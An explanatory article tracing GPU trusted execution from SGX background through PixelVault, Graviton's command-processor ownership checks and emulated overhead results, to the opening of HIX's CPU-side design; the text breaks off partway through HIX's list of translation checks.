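# GPU trusted execution from the Graviton and HIX prototypes to the Nvidia H100

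## Why GPUs had no trusted execution environment before 2018

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor or device that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and privileged software, and that can prove its state to outsiders. Cloud customers use TEEs to run confidential work on computers they don't own. Makers of central processors (CPUs) built them first. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are highly parallel chips that run much of the world's machine learning. Researchers published two early designs for GPU TEEs, Graviton in 2018 and HIX in 2019, and the chip maker Nvidia released a confidential computing mode for its H100 GPU in 2023.

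Before 2018, a program could protect its data inside a CPU's TEE, but it lost that protection when it handed work to a GPU. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) described this as a forced trade-off between security and performance.

### What a TEE promises

A TEE provides confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what is inside) and integrity (they cannot change it unnoticed). These protections are of little use to a customer who cannot tell a real TEE from an imitation, so a TEE also provides attestation, a signed report of the device's identity, firmware and settings that a remote party can check.

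*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes how attestation works. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the code and data loaded into the protected area and signs the hash with an attestation key. The manufacturer certifies that only genuine hardware holds that key. The customer checks the signature and the certificate, compares the hash with the value she expects, and agrees on an encryption key in the same exchange. She sends her secrets only after completing these steps. The machine's owner can still load any software, but the customer will refuse to send data to software whose hash is wrong.

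A trusted execution environment depends on a root of trust, the hardware that holds a device's secret identity key and starts the chain of checks at boot. The trusted computing base (TCB), which designers try to keep small, is the wider set of hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

Graviton and HIX both build on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a CPU design that protects part of an application, called an enclave. The operating system still manages memory even though it is outside the trusted computing base (TCB), and how SGX handles this matters for every later GPU design.

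At boot, the firmware sets aside a range of main memory, which the processor treats as a pool of 4 KB pages for enclaves. The untrusted operating system assigns these pages to enclaves and writes the page tables, which translate a program's virtual addresses into physical ones. But the processor keeps its own record of every protected page, which no software can access. According to McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues in *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, each entry names the enclave that owns the page, the virtual address at which that enclave may use it, and the permitted kinds of access. When a program accesses memory, the processor checks this record as well as the page tables during address translation. If a peripheral device or software outside the enclave tries to read a protected page, the processor treats the address as nonexistent memory. The operating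 system can therefore withhold memory from an enclave, but it cannot read the enclave's memory by rewriting the page tables.

The operating system also loads the enclave's initial contents, so they are not secret. The processor hashes them in 256-byte blocks as they are loaded, and once the enclave is complete, no more pages can be added this way. The enclave receives secrets later, over the encrypted channel that attestation sets up.

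Main memory sits on separate chips from the processor, where an attacker with a probe could read or alter it. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes Intel's defence, a hardware unit that encrypts each 64-byte line as it leaves the processor and computes an authentication tag to expose tampering. To stop an attacker from putting back an old line with its old, valid tag, the unit also keeps a counter for every line and uses it to compute the tag. It protects these counters with a tree of further counters and tags whose root never leaves the processor chip. Reading one line can therefore require fetching several others to check it. If a check fails, the unit locks the memory controller and the machine has to reboot. The protected region, including the tree, was 128 MB by default.

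Later CPU designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, extended the TEE to cover a whole virtual machine and shield it from the host. Such a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Its main adversary is the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines and assigns devices to them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) notes that devices cannot read a CVM's private memory, which the processor encrypts under a key unique to that CVM. To send data to a device, software inside the CVM encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in unprotected host memory. A disk can store the data in encrypted form, but a GPU has to compute on it, and an ordinary GPU had no way to receive it safely.

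### One job on an ordinary GPU

To multiply two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, an application calls the runtime, a library in Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. The runtime turns each call into GPU commands. The GPU driver, the layer below the runtime, allocates GPU memory and submits the commands. It normally runs as part of the operating system. Commands and data travel between the host processor and the GPU over a bus called PCIe. On the GPU, the command processor fetches the commands and passes them to a copy engine, which moves data, or to the compute engine, which runs GPU kernels (programs for the GPU's cores). The host accesses the GPU's registers and memory through ordinary memory addresses, which is called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO).

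Volos and colleagues trace a job through this stack. The runtime first creates a context, a set of GPU resources with its own address space. The driver then builds page tables for the context in GPU memory and opens a channel, the queue through which the context will submit commands. Next, the runtime copies the GPU kernel's code to the GPU, and at this point a hostile operating system can replace that code with its own.

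Next the application requests GPU memory for the two input matrices and the result. The driver picks physical pages and writes the mappings into the page tables. Nothing prevents the driver from also mapping the same pages into the address space of a process the attacker controls.

To move the input matrices, the runtime places them in a buffer in host memory and queues a command with the source and destination addresses. The copy engine then fetches them by direct memory access (DMA). The operating system can read or alter the matrices while they wait in the buffer, and someone with a probe on the PCIe bus can record them in transit. Running the application inside an SGX enclave does not help, because the matrices have to leave the enclave in readable form for the GPU to use them.

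To launch a GPU kernel, the runtime writes a group of commands into a buffer and updates a register over MMIO, which prompts the command processor to fetch the group. The commands specify the code's address and entry point, the number of threads and the parameters. An attacker who edits them can make the GPU run other code, or the right code on the wrong data. While the GPU kernel runs, privileged software can read GPU memory directly over MMIO or dispatch a second, malicious GPU kernel.

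The result returns through the same kind of host buffer and is exposed in the same way. After the application frees its GPU memory, the next owner of those pages can read any data left in them unless they are cleared first.

A hypervisor can also mount attacks because it controls which virtual machine gets which device, even on GPUs that divide themselves into several virtual devices in hardware. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced HIX, identifies bus routing as another weakness. Privileged software manages the address map that routes each request to main memory or to a device, so it can redirect commands that an honest program sends to the GPU.

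### The power of the page tables

Encryption might close some of these openings. If the application and the GPU shared a key, the copied matrices and launch commands could pass through the host encrypted. Memory mapping is harder to secure, because the GPU relies on it to isolate users from one another.

Each channel has its own page tables, and a GPU kernel can access only the physical memory those tables map. Only these tables isolate two users on one GPU, and the driver writes both users' tables. Suppose a victim's matrix is in physical page P. A compromised driver adds an entry pointing to P to the attacker's page table, and the attacker's GPU kernel then reads the matrix through an ordinary memory access. The hardware cannot block the read because it holds no separate record of who owns P. Encrypting the matrix on the bus does not prevent this, because the GPU must decrypt it before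 it can compute. The driver could also take P from the victim and give it to someone else without clearing it.

The operating system on an SGX machine also writes page tables, but the processor detects false entries by checking them against its record of page ownership. GPUs had no such record before Graviton proposed one.

*Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed that security also depends on an uncompromised driver in the opposite direction, where a GPU reads CPU memory. The driver checks access rights in software when it creates the mapping, and the CPU does not check them afterwards. The researchers patched Nvidia's driver in memory while it was running. An unprivileged GPU program could then map any page of CPU memory and, in one demonstration, raise the privileges of a chosen process. A separate hardware unit, the IOMMU, can restrict such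 accesses, but several major Linux distributions shipped with Intel's version switched off, and the researchers also found a way around it in its strictest mode.

### Why SGX could not simply move to the GPU

Copying SGX would have meant encrypting GPU memory and protecting it with a tree of counters. Volos and colleagues asserted in 2018 that this would use too much memory capacity and bandwidth. Simulations in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (Yuan, Yudha and colleagues, 2021) largely support this claim, at least for a direct copy. They modelled an Nvidia GPU of the 2017 Volta generation with 4 GB of protected memory. The counters, tags and tree took up about 290 MB, and the GPU completed 65.9% fewer instructions per cycle on average and 91% fewer in the worst program.

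The slowdown came mainly from the extra memory traffic needed to fetch counters and tags. When the researchers set the encryption delay to zero, performance hardly improved, because a GPU hides delay by switching among thousands of threads. When they gave the simulated chip a perfect cache for counters and tags, nearly all the loss disappeared. Programs that already use most of the memory bandwidth have little to spare for this extra traffic. The 65.9% figure is somewhat pessimistic, since that version of the model left out the hardware that merges repeated requests for the same line.

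*Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found performance losses of 45% to 78% on memory-heavy programs when a CPU scheme was applied unchanged. GPU programs tend to write every part of a large block of memory the same number of times, whether once or more, so many lines can share one counter. Sharing counters, together with an earlier improvement to the tags, cut the average loss to 2.9%. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) rearranged the security data to suit GPU caches and cut the average overhead from 59% to 17%. These simulations showed that GPU memory could be encrypted with a tolerable slowdown, but only with a scheme designed for GPUs. Na and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure the problem.

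The other half of SGX, the ownership check during address translation, faced a different problem: translation was already a bottleneck on GPUs. A GPU keeps recent translations in a small cache, the TLB. When an address is missing from it, the hardware has to walk through several levels of page table. *Improving Multi-Application Concurrency Support Within the GPU Memory System* (2017) reports that one such miss often stalls several warps (groups of threads that the GPU schedules together). After a handful of misses, the GPU may have no warp ready to run, so it can't hide the delay by switching to another one as it usually does. On chips that combine a CPU and a GPU, Sohi and co-authors measured an average performance loss of 32% compared with an ideal translation unit. Both results are for ordinary translation without a security check. They make it plausible that an SGX-style check would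 hurt performance, as Volos and colleagues claimed, but they don't establish by how much.

Nvidia also published little about how its GPUs worked inside, and outsiders learned much of what they knew from volunteers who reverse-engineered the driver. Gu and colleagues call the immutability of commercial GPUs one of the greatest obstacles to research in this area, because academics cannot alter the hardware and firmware as a vendor can, and must emulate their changes or work around the chip as sold. I think this was a bigger reason for the long absence of GPU trusted execution than performance overhead, since Graviton soon showed on paper that a design could avoid most of that overhead.

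### PixelVault

*PixelVault* (Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) was designed to keep a server's cryptographic keys safe on an unmodified Nvidia GTX 480, even from an attacker who had taken over the host. It stored the encrypted keys in GPU memory and kept the master key that decrypted them only in the GPU's registers, small stores inside its cores that the host could not address. A single GPU kernel ran continuously, checking a shared region of host memory for requests and doing the encryption itself. Its code was small enough to stay in the GPU's instruction cache, so overwriting the copy in memory should have had no effect. GPUs of that generation also ran each kernel to completion without interruption, so an intruder should have been able only to kill the program, which would destroy the master key.

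The scheme relied on the machine being uncompromised when PixelVault started. It also relied on many assumptions about hardware details that Nvidia had not documented, which Zhu and colleagues tested on Nvidia cards of the same generation and the next.

The researchers found unpublished registers that flush the instruction cache and used them to replace the code of a running GPU kernel, turning a matrix addition into a subtraction. Finding the code in GPU memory took 3.1 seconds, which is short enough to attack a program designed to run indefinitely. With a modified debugger, they also recovered register contents after a GPU kernel had ended, as long as another kernel launched alongside it was still running. PixelVault's use of two command streams made this possible. The simplest attack relied on a change to the CUDA debugger. In version 4.2, which PixelVault used, the debugger could attach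 to a running GPU kernel only if the programmer had compiled it for debugging. Version 5.0 removed this restriction. The researchers wrote a GPU program that imitated part of PixelVault, attached the debugger, and read the program's encryption key.

They concluded that GPUs "cannot contribute to the trusted computing base". This seems right to me for GPUs as sold. PixelVault's design treated a gap in Nvidia's software as a property of the chip, and a routine update closed the gap. The conclusion does not apply to a GPU whose maker builds isolation into it and commits to keeping that isolation.

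### The attacker the field assumed

By the end of the decade, researchers had settled on roughly the same adversary: an attacker who controls all the privileged software on the host, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the GPU driver, and wants to read or corrupt a customer's data. This attacker could be a malicious cloud administrator or an outsider who has broken into the host.

The designs differ in how much physical access they assume the attacker has. For Graviton, Volos and colleagues assumed an attacker who could snoop on the PCIe bus and the host's memory bus. For HIX, Jang and colleagues assumed an attacker limited to software, because they wanted to leave the GPU unmodified and an unmodified GPU has no defense against someone who injects packets into the bus. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's threat model again treats the bus as hostile.

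Graviton and HIX both exclude denial of service from their threat models. An operator who controls the machine can always refuse to run a job, regardless of any isolation inside the GPU. Both also exclude side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or memory access patterns, and this is more of a concession. Volos and colleagues called efficient countermeasures an open problem, and CPU designs had not solved it either. Intel's memory encryption hides what an enclave writes, but not when or where it writes.

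Volos and colleagues also excluded attackers who open the chip package. Server GPUs had begun to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the package next to the GPU chip and connects to it through silicon. Tapping that link is far harder than probing wires on a circuit board, so they trusted the memory and left it unencrypted, which meant they didn't need the counters and trees. The H100's threat model makes the same assumption. Na and colleagues objected that many GPUs use cheaper GDDR memory on separate chips, where the assumption fails.

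## 2018: Graviton puts isolation in the GPU's command processor

Graviton adds a record of page ownership to the GPU. The GPU driver still decides where in GPU memory a program's code and data should go, but it can no longer write the page tables itself. It has to send each change as a request to the command processor, which checks who owns the pages and makes the change only if other programs still can't access the owner's data.

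Volos and colleagues, two researchers at Microsoft and one at the University of Lisbon, presented Graviton in a paper in October 2018. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, date the formal study of TEEs for accelerators to this paper. Of the 51 designs they survey, 31 share Graviton's basic approach of putting the controlling logic on the accelerator, or on hardware attached to it, rather than in the host's software.

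An SGX processor checks a similar record during address translation, but extra delay at that step would hurt a GPU's performance. Graviton's command processor checks its record only when a mapping changes. The GPU can then translate addresses at its usual speed, relying on the page tables because only the command processor can write to them. Graviton therefore leaves the GPU's cores, memory management unit and memory controller unchanged, and adds its new logic to the command processor and the PCIe bus controller.

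Volos and colleagues rejected a simpler design that isolates users by giving each channel a fixed share of GPU memory in hardware, because memory would sit idle whenever a channel did not need its full share. The design would also keep channels from sharing pages efficiently. CUDA programs rely on such sharing for streams, which overlap copying with computation by running several channels over the same address space.

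Graviton protects a secure context, which is a set of GPU memory, command queues and registers tied to a public and private key pair. The customer's GPU runtime holds the private key and must run where the attacker cannot reach it, either in a TEE on the host's CPU or on a trusted machine at the customer's site. In the cloud setting that the design mainly addresses, Graviton needs the CPU TEE, although *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, wrongly states that it avoids this need. In their conference talk, Volos and colleagues listed the trusted computing base as the GPU package with its memory, the CPU package with its TEE, and the runtime inside that TEE. It excludes the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor.

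### From the factory key to a secure channel

During manufacturing, the GPU's maker burns a secret endorsement key into fuses on the chip. This key is the root of trust and never leaves the package. Each time the GPU boots, it generates a new pair of attestation keys, stores the private one in the command processor and signs the public one with the endorsement key. The driver sends the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of public endorsement keys and issues a certificate. An untrusted driver can safely relay the key and store the certificate, since any alteration would invalidate the signature.

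An application that wants a secure context then sets up a channel as follows:

1. The runtime supplies a public key. The driver picks GPU memory for the channel's page directory, the top level of its page tables, and sends the command processor a CH_CREATE command with the channel's number, the directory's address and the public key.
2. The command processor generates a symmetric key, the channel encryption key, and stores it with a counter in memory that only the command processor can access.
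3. It encrypts the channel key under the runtime's public key and places the result in a report, together with a hash of that public key, the channel number, the firmware version, and flags showing whether debugging and preemption are on. It signs the report with the attestation key.
4. The driver hands the report and the certificate to the runtime. The runtime verifies the certificate and the signature, compares the hash with that of its own public key, and decrypts the channel key.

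The hash matters because the driver carries the messages. A hostile driver could replace the runtime's public key with its own in the first step to learn the channel key. But the signed report would then contain the hash of the driver's key, and the runtime would stop.

PixelVault was insecure because a debugger could read its secrets from a running GPU kernel. Graviton's debugging flag addresses this by letting a customer reject a GPU that has debugging switched on. According to Volos and colleagues, an attacker cannot enable debugging later, because the request would have to come from the runtime, which runs inside the CPU's TEE.

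From this point, the runtime uses AES-GCM to encrypt every group of commands it sends over the channel. This cipher mode hides the contents and detects tampering. The runtime also includes the counter in each encryption, so if the driver drops, repeats or reorders a group, the counters no longer match and the command processor rejects what it receives.

### Memory regions and the ownership table

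Graviton divides the GPU's memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region over MMIO, as on an ordinary GPU, and the driver uses it for non-sensitive objects such as synchronization buffers. The protected region holds code, data and page tables. The driver can choose where to place new objects in this region but cannot read or write it, so only the GPU's own engines have access. Neither the host nor the compute and copy engines can access the hidden region, where the command processor keeps its channel keys and ownership records.

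Simple range checks are enough to enforce these borders. The PCIe controller compares the address of each MMIO access with the limits of the regions, and the command processor does the same for commands that change page tables. Untrusted host software sets the size of each region at startup. An operator who makes the protected region too small can stop customers from creating secure contexts, but this is denial of service, which the threat model excludes.

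Volos and colleagues state the goal as four invariants. Take a physical page P that holds sensitive content and belongs to a secure context:

- No channel of a different context can map P.
- Nobody can unmap P without authorization from the holder of the channel key.
- Untrusted software on the host cannot access P over MMIO.
- The contents of P are gone before a channel of a different context can map it.

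Sensitive content includes the application's code and data, as well as the page tables, page directories and channel descriptors (the records that point to the directories) of every channel, even those created without a request for protection. Otherwise a driver could write P's address into the unguarded tables of an ordinary channel without touching the victim's tables. Volos and colleagues hold that the four invariants together imply isolation, but they do not formally prove that their commands preserve the invariants.

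To enforce the first two invariants, the command processor keeps a table in the hidden region with one entry for each 4 KB page of protected memory. Each entry records which channel owns the page, whether it is free or mapped, how many channels map it, and whether it is locked, meaning that only the key holder may release it. Two more fields let the command processor work out the page's virtual address and tell whether a page table still contains entries.

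Each entry takes 64 bits. A GPU with 6 GB of memory has about 1.57 million such pages, so the table occupies 12 MB, or 0.2% of the memory. The counters and tree of SGX-style encryption would need far more space, but they guard against physical attacks on memory chips, which Graviton's table is not designed to stop.

### The new commands

Five new commands let the driver manage memory without touching the tables.

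| Command | Effect | What the command processor requires |
|---|---|---|
| CH_CREATE | Creates a channel and installs its page directory | The directory and channel descriptor lie on free pages in the protected region |
| CH_PDE | Installs or removes a page table | A new table lies on free protected pages or already belongs to the same context; an old one is unlocked or empty |
| CH_PTE | Adds or removes mappings to physical pages | New pages are free or already belong to the same context; removing a locked page needs authorization |
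| CH_MEASURE | Returns a hash of the contents of a range of pages | Nothing further; the channel key authenticates the answer |
| CH_DESTROY | Removes a channel and frees its memory | Authorization for a secure channel, or else the command processor wipes the pages first |

The authorization is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the channel key can compute. For CH_PTE, the tag covers the channel number, the virtual address and the size of the memory to release, and it also depends on the counter.

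The command processor also takes over two tasks that a hostile driver could skip. It clears the pages of a new directory or page table before using them, so that leftover contents cannot act as mappings. After changing a mapping, it flushes the GPU's cache of recent address translations, since an old translation would otherwise keep working after the page had been reassigned.

CH_DESTROY is an exception to the second invariant. An application may crash before it can authorize anything, and without another way to recover its memory, the GPU would gradually fill up with locked pages. The command processor therefore accepts an unauthorized CH_DESTROY, but it first wipes the pages that only this channel was using, then frees them. A malicious driver can use the command to kill a running job, but the memory it gets back has been wiped.

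Commands reach the GPU only through channels, and the driver does not have the key to a secure channel, so it needs another way to send requests. Graviton lets the driver create bootstrap channels, whose page tables are in unprotected memory. The command processor recognizes a bootstrap channel by the address of its descriptor. It does not pass commands from a bootstrap channel to the copy or compute engines, and it accepts only commands that configure non-bootstrap channels. Without the second restriction, a driver could register a victim's pages as the page tables of a bootstrap channel and then corrupt them with valid commands.

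### A driver tries to map a victim's page

Suppose again that a victim's matrix occupies physical page P, and that a compromised driver tries to let an attacker's GPU kernel read it. On an ordinary GPU, the driver only has to write one entry into the attacker's page table.

On a Graviton GPU, the driver has to send a CH_PTE command that specifies the attacker's channel and page P. The command processor looks up P in the ownership table and finds that it is mapped and belongs to the victim's channel. Two channels of one context may share a page, so the command processor next compares the hashes of the public keys behind the two channels. The hashes differ, so the command fails, the attacker's page table is unchanged, and the driver finds an error code in a register.

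If the driver tries to bypass the check by writing the entry over MMIO, the PCIe controller blocks the access because the attacker's page table is in the protected region. The driver also cannot free P first and then claim it for the attacker, because P is locked and the driver cannot compute the authorization code. Replaying a code from an earlier, genuine request fails too, because the counter has changed since then.

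The driver can also attack before the matrix arrives, by responding to the victim's memory request with pages in the unprotected region, where the host can read them. The command processor allows this because even a secure channel needs some unprotected pages for synchronization. After each allocation, CH_PTE returns a summary, authenticated with the channel key, that gives the number of pages in the protected region. The runtime checks this number before it puts anything sensitive into the memory.

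The fourth invariant also depends partly on software. When an application frees memory normally, the runtime launches a small GPU kernel to overwrite the pages before it authorizes unmapping them. A bug in the runtime could leave a customer's own data behind for the next user.

### Copying data and launching work

The ownership checks protect a matrix once it is on the GPU. For the transfer, the matrix is encrypted, and Graviton decrypts it with a GPU kernel rather than a hardware unit.

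The runtime first copies this decryption kernel to the GPU unencrypted, since its code is not secret. An attacker could still replace the code in transit, so the runtime issues CH_MEASURE for the pages that contain the kernel and compares the returned hash with one it computed inside the CPU's TEE. If the hashes match, the GPU has the right code, and the runtime can use it for all later transfers.

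To move the matrix, the runtime encrypts it inside the TEE under a fresh key and places the ciphertext in ordinary host memory. It then sends an encrypted command over the secure channel to make the copy engine fetch the data into protected GPU memory. A second encrypted command launches the decryption kernel, with the data's address, its key and the expected authentication tag as parameters. The kernel computes the tag of the copied data and, if it matches the expected tag, decrypts the matrix in place. Results go back to the host under the same kind of protection.

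To launch the application's own GPU kernel, the runtime sends the kernel's code and constants by secure copy, then issues the launch command over the channel. The operating system can see that a transfer or launch is happening and observe its timing, but cannot read or alter it. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues later criticized GPU TEE proposals for leaving side channels open.

Preemption, which pauses one GPU kernel so that another can run, is also a risk because the second kernel might read the first one's data from registers or caches. *Peripheral device with resource isolation* (Volos and Vaswani, 2022), Microsoft's patent on the same design, filed in June 2018, turns preemption off for secure channels. The conference paper sketches how to support preemption by flushing this data or saving it in the hidden region until the first kernel resumes.

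Because the cipher is in software, a customer can change it without new hardware, but secure copies are slow. In the prototype, an ordinary copy of 64 MB took 11 milliseconds and a secure one took 177. AES decryption on the GPU took 88 of those milliseconds, and computing the authentication tag on the CPU took another 52. Volos and colleagues attributed these delays to the lack of instructions for AES on the GPU and for SHA-3, the hash function they used for the tag, on the CPU. Nvidia later gave the H100 a hardware engine for AES-GCM.

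### The case for trusting memory inside the package

The decryption kernel leaves the matrix in GPU memory as plain, readable data. Graviton is therefore only as safe as that memory.

Volos and colleagues trusted the GPU's memory because they assumed it would be stacked memory, which sits inside the GPU package. A silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon beneath the memory and the GPU's cores, carries the wiring between them. To eavesdrop, an attacker would have to open the package and tap connections inside it while keeping the chip working. The researchers judged this extremely difficult even for someone with physical access to the server.

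The Graviton paper gives no experiment or cost estimate for such an attack, so this is an engineering judgment. The paper also says the judgment does not cover the case where the company that assembles the package inserts a malicious chip between the GPU and its memory. Among Nvidia's server GPUs of the time, the P100 and V100 had stacked memory, but the P40 and T4 used memory chips outside the package, so the argument did not fit them. Much of the design nevertheless depends on trusting the memory, which lets the GPU avoid the overhead of encrypting it.

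Wang and colleagues find that many of the designs they survey also lack memory encryption and cannot withstand physical attacks. This weakness matters most for Graviton on GPUs whose memory is outside the package. Graviton's prototype used such a card, the GTX Titan Black, which NVIDIA lists with 6,144 MB of GDDR5, a kind of memory that comes on separate chips. It therefore would not have been secure under Graviton's own threat model. The timing results still hold, because Graviton adds no work to ordinary memory accesses whether the memory is inside or outside the package.

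An interposer also does not prevent software attacks on memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight such flips on an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR6 memory and none on an A100, whose memory is inside the package. This weakly supports Graviton's assumption, but an RTX 3080 with GDDR6 showed no flips either, so the experiment does not establish that the memory's location made the difference.

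### Emulating the missing hardware

Nobody outside a GPU manufacturer could build Graviton in 2018, because users could not reprogram the command processors in GPUs on the market. The researchers emulated the new functions on two Nvidia cards, a GTX 780 and a GTX Titan Black, and reported figures for the Titan Black. They replaced Nvidia's closed software with open-source equivalents, using ocelot for the CUDA runtime, gdev for the layer beneath it, and nouveau for the driver. Members of the team later worked with the British company Graphcore on a chip that had hardware support for trusted execution.

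To emulate each new command, the modified runtime broke it into 32-bit pieces. For each piece, it sent the GPU a short series of existing commands that wrote the piece into a register and then interrupted the host. An interrupt handler in the driver read the register. Once the handler had collected the whole command, it did the ownership checks and changed the page tables itself, accessing GPU memory over the PCIe bus.

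The part of Graviton meant to guard against the driver therefore ran inside the driver. The application and the runtime did not run in an SGX enclave either. The prototype shows that the software can work with the new interface and gives an idea of the performance overhead. It does not test whether a real command processor would withstand an attack.

The new commands probably take longer in emulation than they would on real hardware, which would need no interrupts and would not have to cross the bus to read the ownership table. In emulation, mapping eight small pages took about 125 microseconds, including 82 for interrupt handling and 14 for the ownership checks. For eight large pages, the checks took 297 microseconds because the table has one entry per 4 KB, so each 128 KB page has 32 entries.

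Some overhead would remain on real hardware. The time to create a context rose from 78 to 253 milliseconds, mostly because of generating an RSA key pair. The time to load a program's GPU kernels rose from 1.7 to 85 milliseconds, because the runtime has to install and measure the decryption kernel before it can transfer anything else. Most applications do both once, at startup.

Decrypting launch commands mattered more. The prototype did this on the host's CPU, which took about 3 microseconds per launch. To estimate how a decryption engine inside the command processor would perform, the researchers built a second mode that sent the commands to the GPU unencrypted and added a delay equal to the time such an engine would take. They calculated the delay, around 30 nanoseconds, from the published speed of a commercial encryption circuit.

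### What the 17 to 33% range measures

The main test trained a small image-recognition network on Cifar-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. With decryption on the CPU, initialization slowed by 73%, testing by 57% and training by 53%. The network's accuracy did not change.

Authenticating launch commands accounted for 66% of the overhead in testing and 77% in training, because the network runs many short GPU kernels, one for each layer and batch, and each launch required encryption and decryption. With the assumed engine, that part of the slowdown fell from 35–41% to 5–7%, and the overhead of the whole run was 17%.

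The second test trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on MNIST's handwritten digits. Training ran 33% slower. The autoencoder's layers are simpler than the first network's, so it computes less on each batch and spends a larger share of its time on secure copying.

BlackScholes, a program that prices financial options, ran 26% slower. It launches one long GPU kernel per batch, and decrypting launches hardly slows it. The overhead of isolation came mainly from setting up the context and loading the code. In their talk, Volos and colleagues concluded more generally that the overhead depends on how much a program computes for each byte it moves.

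In the abstract, Volos and colleagues summarize these results as low overheads of 17% to 33%. They mention emulation there, but not that the 17% figure depends on a decryption engine that no GPU had. Without that engine, all three phases of the Cifar-10 run slowed by at least 53%, so the whole run must have slowed by at least that much, and the overheads would have ranged from 26% to at least 53%.

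The patent reports an earlier round of measurements, made without the engine. In that round, the three phases of Cifar-10 slowed by 90%, 56% and 39%, and the full run by 40%. BlackScholes slowed by 44% on its first batch and 35% on later ones. Both rounds trained the Cifar-10 network on 10,000 batches of 200 images and tested it after every 250 batches, so the differences suggest how much the overhead depends on the details of a prototype.

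The assumption of an encryption engine is plausible, because circuits of the required speed were on sale and the estimate used the data sheet of one. It is less certain that a manufacturer could have fitted one into a command processor without side effects, and adding a delay in an emulator cannot test that. The workloads were also small by the standards of the time, so the results provide little evidence about models that fill a GPU's memory or need more than one GPU.

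### Work left undone

Volos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not moved the runtime into SGX, though they expected existing tools for running unmodified programs in enclaves to make this possible. None of their measurements therefore included the overhead of the enclave itself. They also wanted to find out whether Graviton could work without a CPU TEE.

Graviton also deferred support for secure multi-GPU work and for on-demand paging, in which the GPU fetches a page from host memory only when a program first needs it.

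As programs allocate and free memory, the free pages become scattered in small gaps. A normal driver closes these gaps by moving live data together, a process called compaction. Graviton's driver may not touch protected pages, so the gaps persist and can make it hard to place large objects. The researchers left hardware support for compaction to future work.

Graviton's largest obstacle was that it required a GPU manufacturer to change its chips, which no university or cloud company could do alone. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who proposed a software-based alternative called Honeycomb, complained that such changes take a long time to reach production. HIX, which followed Graviton by a few months, avoided the problem by leaving the GPU unchanged and requiring changes to the CPU side instead.

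## 2019: HIX protects the path to an unmodified GPU

Host software normally accesses a GPU through the CPU and the PCIe root complex, the hardware that connects the processor to its devices. The root complex turns each memory-mapped I/O (MMIO) access into a packet and sends it to the GPU. HIX (Heterogeneous Isolated eXecution) protects this path. If the CPU lets only one trusted program access the GPU, other software cannot tamper with the GPU, and the GPU itself needs no modification.

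In HIX, the trusted program is the GPU driver, which runs in an SGX enclave where the operating system cannot read or alter it. Graviton instead leaves the driver in the operating system and checks its requests inside the GPU. Jang and colleagues at KAIST and Columbia University developed HIX in parallel with Graviton and presented it in April 2019. An earlier design, SGXIO, used a trusted hypervisor to protect the path between enclaves and devices, but it depended on device virtualization, which Jang and colleagues considered too slow for GPUs.

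HIX is meant to stop an attacker who controls the host's privileged software. Its security argument depends on the CPU and the GPU card being genuine, on nobody attacking them physically, and on SGX keeping an enclave's code intact and its data secret.

### The driver as an enclave

HIX moves the driver functions that control the GPU out of the operating system's kernel and into an enclave in a separate process, which Jang and colleagues call the GPU enclave. The rest of the driver stays in the kernel and performs harmless services, such as choosing virtual addresses for the GPU's registers.

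The application's CPU code runs in another enclave, the user enclave. It links to a library with almost the same functions as CUDA's driver interface, so programmers can use the GPU much as before. The library encrypts each request and passes it to the GPU enclave, which carries it out. Before sending any data, the customer uses SGX's remote attestation to check that the GPU enclave contains the GPU vendor's unmodified code.

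Standard SGX could protect the driver's code but could not give the driver sole control of the GPU. SGX protects a region of main memory, and the GPU's registers lie outside that region. A hostile operating system could map those registers into its own address space and send commands without going through the driver. HIX therefore extends SGX to cover the GPU's MMIO addresses.

### Registering the GPU

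HIX adds two processor instructions that record which enclave owns which GPU. They follow the pattern of ECREATE and EADD, the SGX instructions that create an enclave and add pages to it.

EGCREATE creates a GPU enclave. It takes the GPU's bus, device and function numbers, which together identify its place on the PCIe bus. The processor checks with the root complex that a physical GPU exists there, so an attacker cannot substitute one emulated in software. The processor registers the GPU only if it has no owner, recording its numbers and the enclave's ID in a table called the GPU enclave control structure (GECS).

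EGADD registers the addresses through which the enclave will use the GPU. For each mapping, the driver supplies a virtual address and the physical MMIO address it should map to. The processor checks that the virtual address is within the enclave's address range and the physical address is within the GPU's, then stores the pair in the trusted GPU MMIO region (TGMR) table. Both tables are in SGX's protected memory, on pages that no software can access.

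If the operating system kills the GPU enclave in the middle of a job, the tables still list the dead enclave as the GPU's owner. No other program, including a new GPU enclave, can then access the GPU or the data left in it. The GPU becomes usable again only after the machine powers off and restarts, which clears the tables and the GPU's memory. An operator can therefore take a GPU out of service by killing one process. If the operating system instead shuts down the enclave normally, the enclave aborts the GPU's work, wipes the data and releases the GPU.

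### Four checks on a new translation

The operating system still writes the CPU's page tables, including the entries that lead to the GPU. As with ordinary SGX pages, the processor checks these entries before using them.

When a program accesses an MMIO address, the processor first looks for a translation in its TLB. If it finds none, a hardware unit called the page table walker fetches the entry that the operating system wrote. Before adding the entry to the TLB, the walker makes four comparisons:

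1. The ID of the running enclave matches the owner recorded in the GECS.
2. The virtual address in the new entry matches the one the GPU enclave requested.
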